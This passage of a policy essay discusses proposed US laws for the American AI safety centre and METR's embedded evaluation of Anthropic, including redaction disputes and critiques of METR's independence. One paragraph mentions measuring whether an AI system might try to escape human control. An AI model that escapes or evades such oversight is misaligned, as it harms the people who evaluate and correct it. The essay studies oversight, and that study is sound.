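Politicians can rewrite an agency's purpose when no statute defines it, as they did at the American centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee debated and amended in the last week of June 2026, would put the centre's existing duties into law. Transformer reports that the bill would also raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed, and order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and have more authority. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Energy, War or State Department, because Commerce's mission of economic growth can conflict with safety.

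Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a more ambitious bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the centre, take it out of NIST and let it license private auditors of frontier AI companies. Each company would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. When Transformer described the draft that summer, they had not introduced it, and most Democrats objected to how broadly it would override state laws.

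A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but would not by itself give it influence. Nobody in government has a legal duty to listen to the centre, and writing its present duties into law would not change that. Congress could create such a duty by requiring officials to consider the centre's results before they block or approve a model.

A law could prevent findings from being suppressed by requiring a public summary of every evaluation within, say, 90 days. Officials could remove details that would help an attacker, but would have to say that they had done so. Under such a law, the White House could not have stopped the centre's public reports in June by issuing an instruction. But companies that share models voluntarily might share fewer if every result became public, so the duty to publish would work best alongside a legal right of access to the models.

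Fixed terms protect people from dismissal over their past employers or unwelcome advice, and Burns might have benefited from one. They also give staff time to learn the job. But they protect bad appointees too, and they don't guarantee that anyone will listen. A president who can't dismiss the head of an agency can stop inviting them to meetings, leaving them in the post without a say in decisions.

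Disclosing funding reduces suspicion most when it happens before a placement begins, because funding that a journalist uncovers later looks as if it was hidden. Disclosure won't help a researcher whose views the minister already knows and dislikes.

Protected dissent is meant to stop people from censoring themselves. Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to send objections to policy through the State Department's Dissent Channel, whose rules require a reply and forbid reprisals. The reply may be a polite refusal, but the channel creates a dated record of who warned about what. An AI agency that kept a similar record could later show whether its safety researchers had ever changed a decision.

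### Evaluators inside the companies

A safety researcher no longer needs a government job to get inside access to an AI company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had begun to receive access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the six-person team's equipment and workspace. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can require redactions. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

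The first assessment came out on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. METR's main result was the doubled pace of improvement mentioned earlier, though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

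METR was willing to disagree with its host in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government tester could have reached the same conclusion but might have needed a minister's permission to publish it.

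However, readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so outsiders know roughly what is missing, which is more than they know about the American centre's unpublished reports.

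Cotra (2026) had warned about this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to keep them, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't find mistakes in an evaluator's judgement or develop better methods, and the public has to trust the evaluator's conclusions.

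In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and it is socially too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's disagreement over the warning threshold, published seven weeks later, is some evidence that these ties have not kept it from disagreeing publicly, but it doesn't address the objections about staffing and authority.

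Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, and a bank can't remove them when it dislikes a report. For now, a researcher at METR can see unreleased work and publish conclusions about it but can't make Anthropic change anything, while a researcher at the EU's AI Office may see less but can help build a case for a fine. A law guaranteeing outside evaluators access would stop a company from ending it at will, but it would also need officials who could tell when a company was giving evaluators less than the law required.
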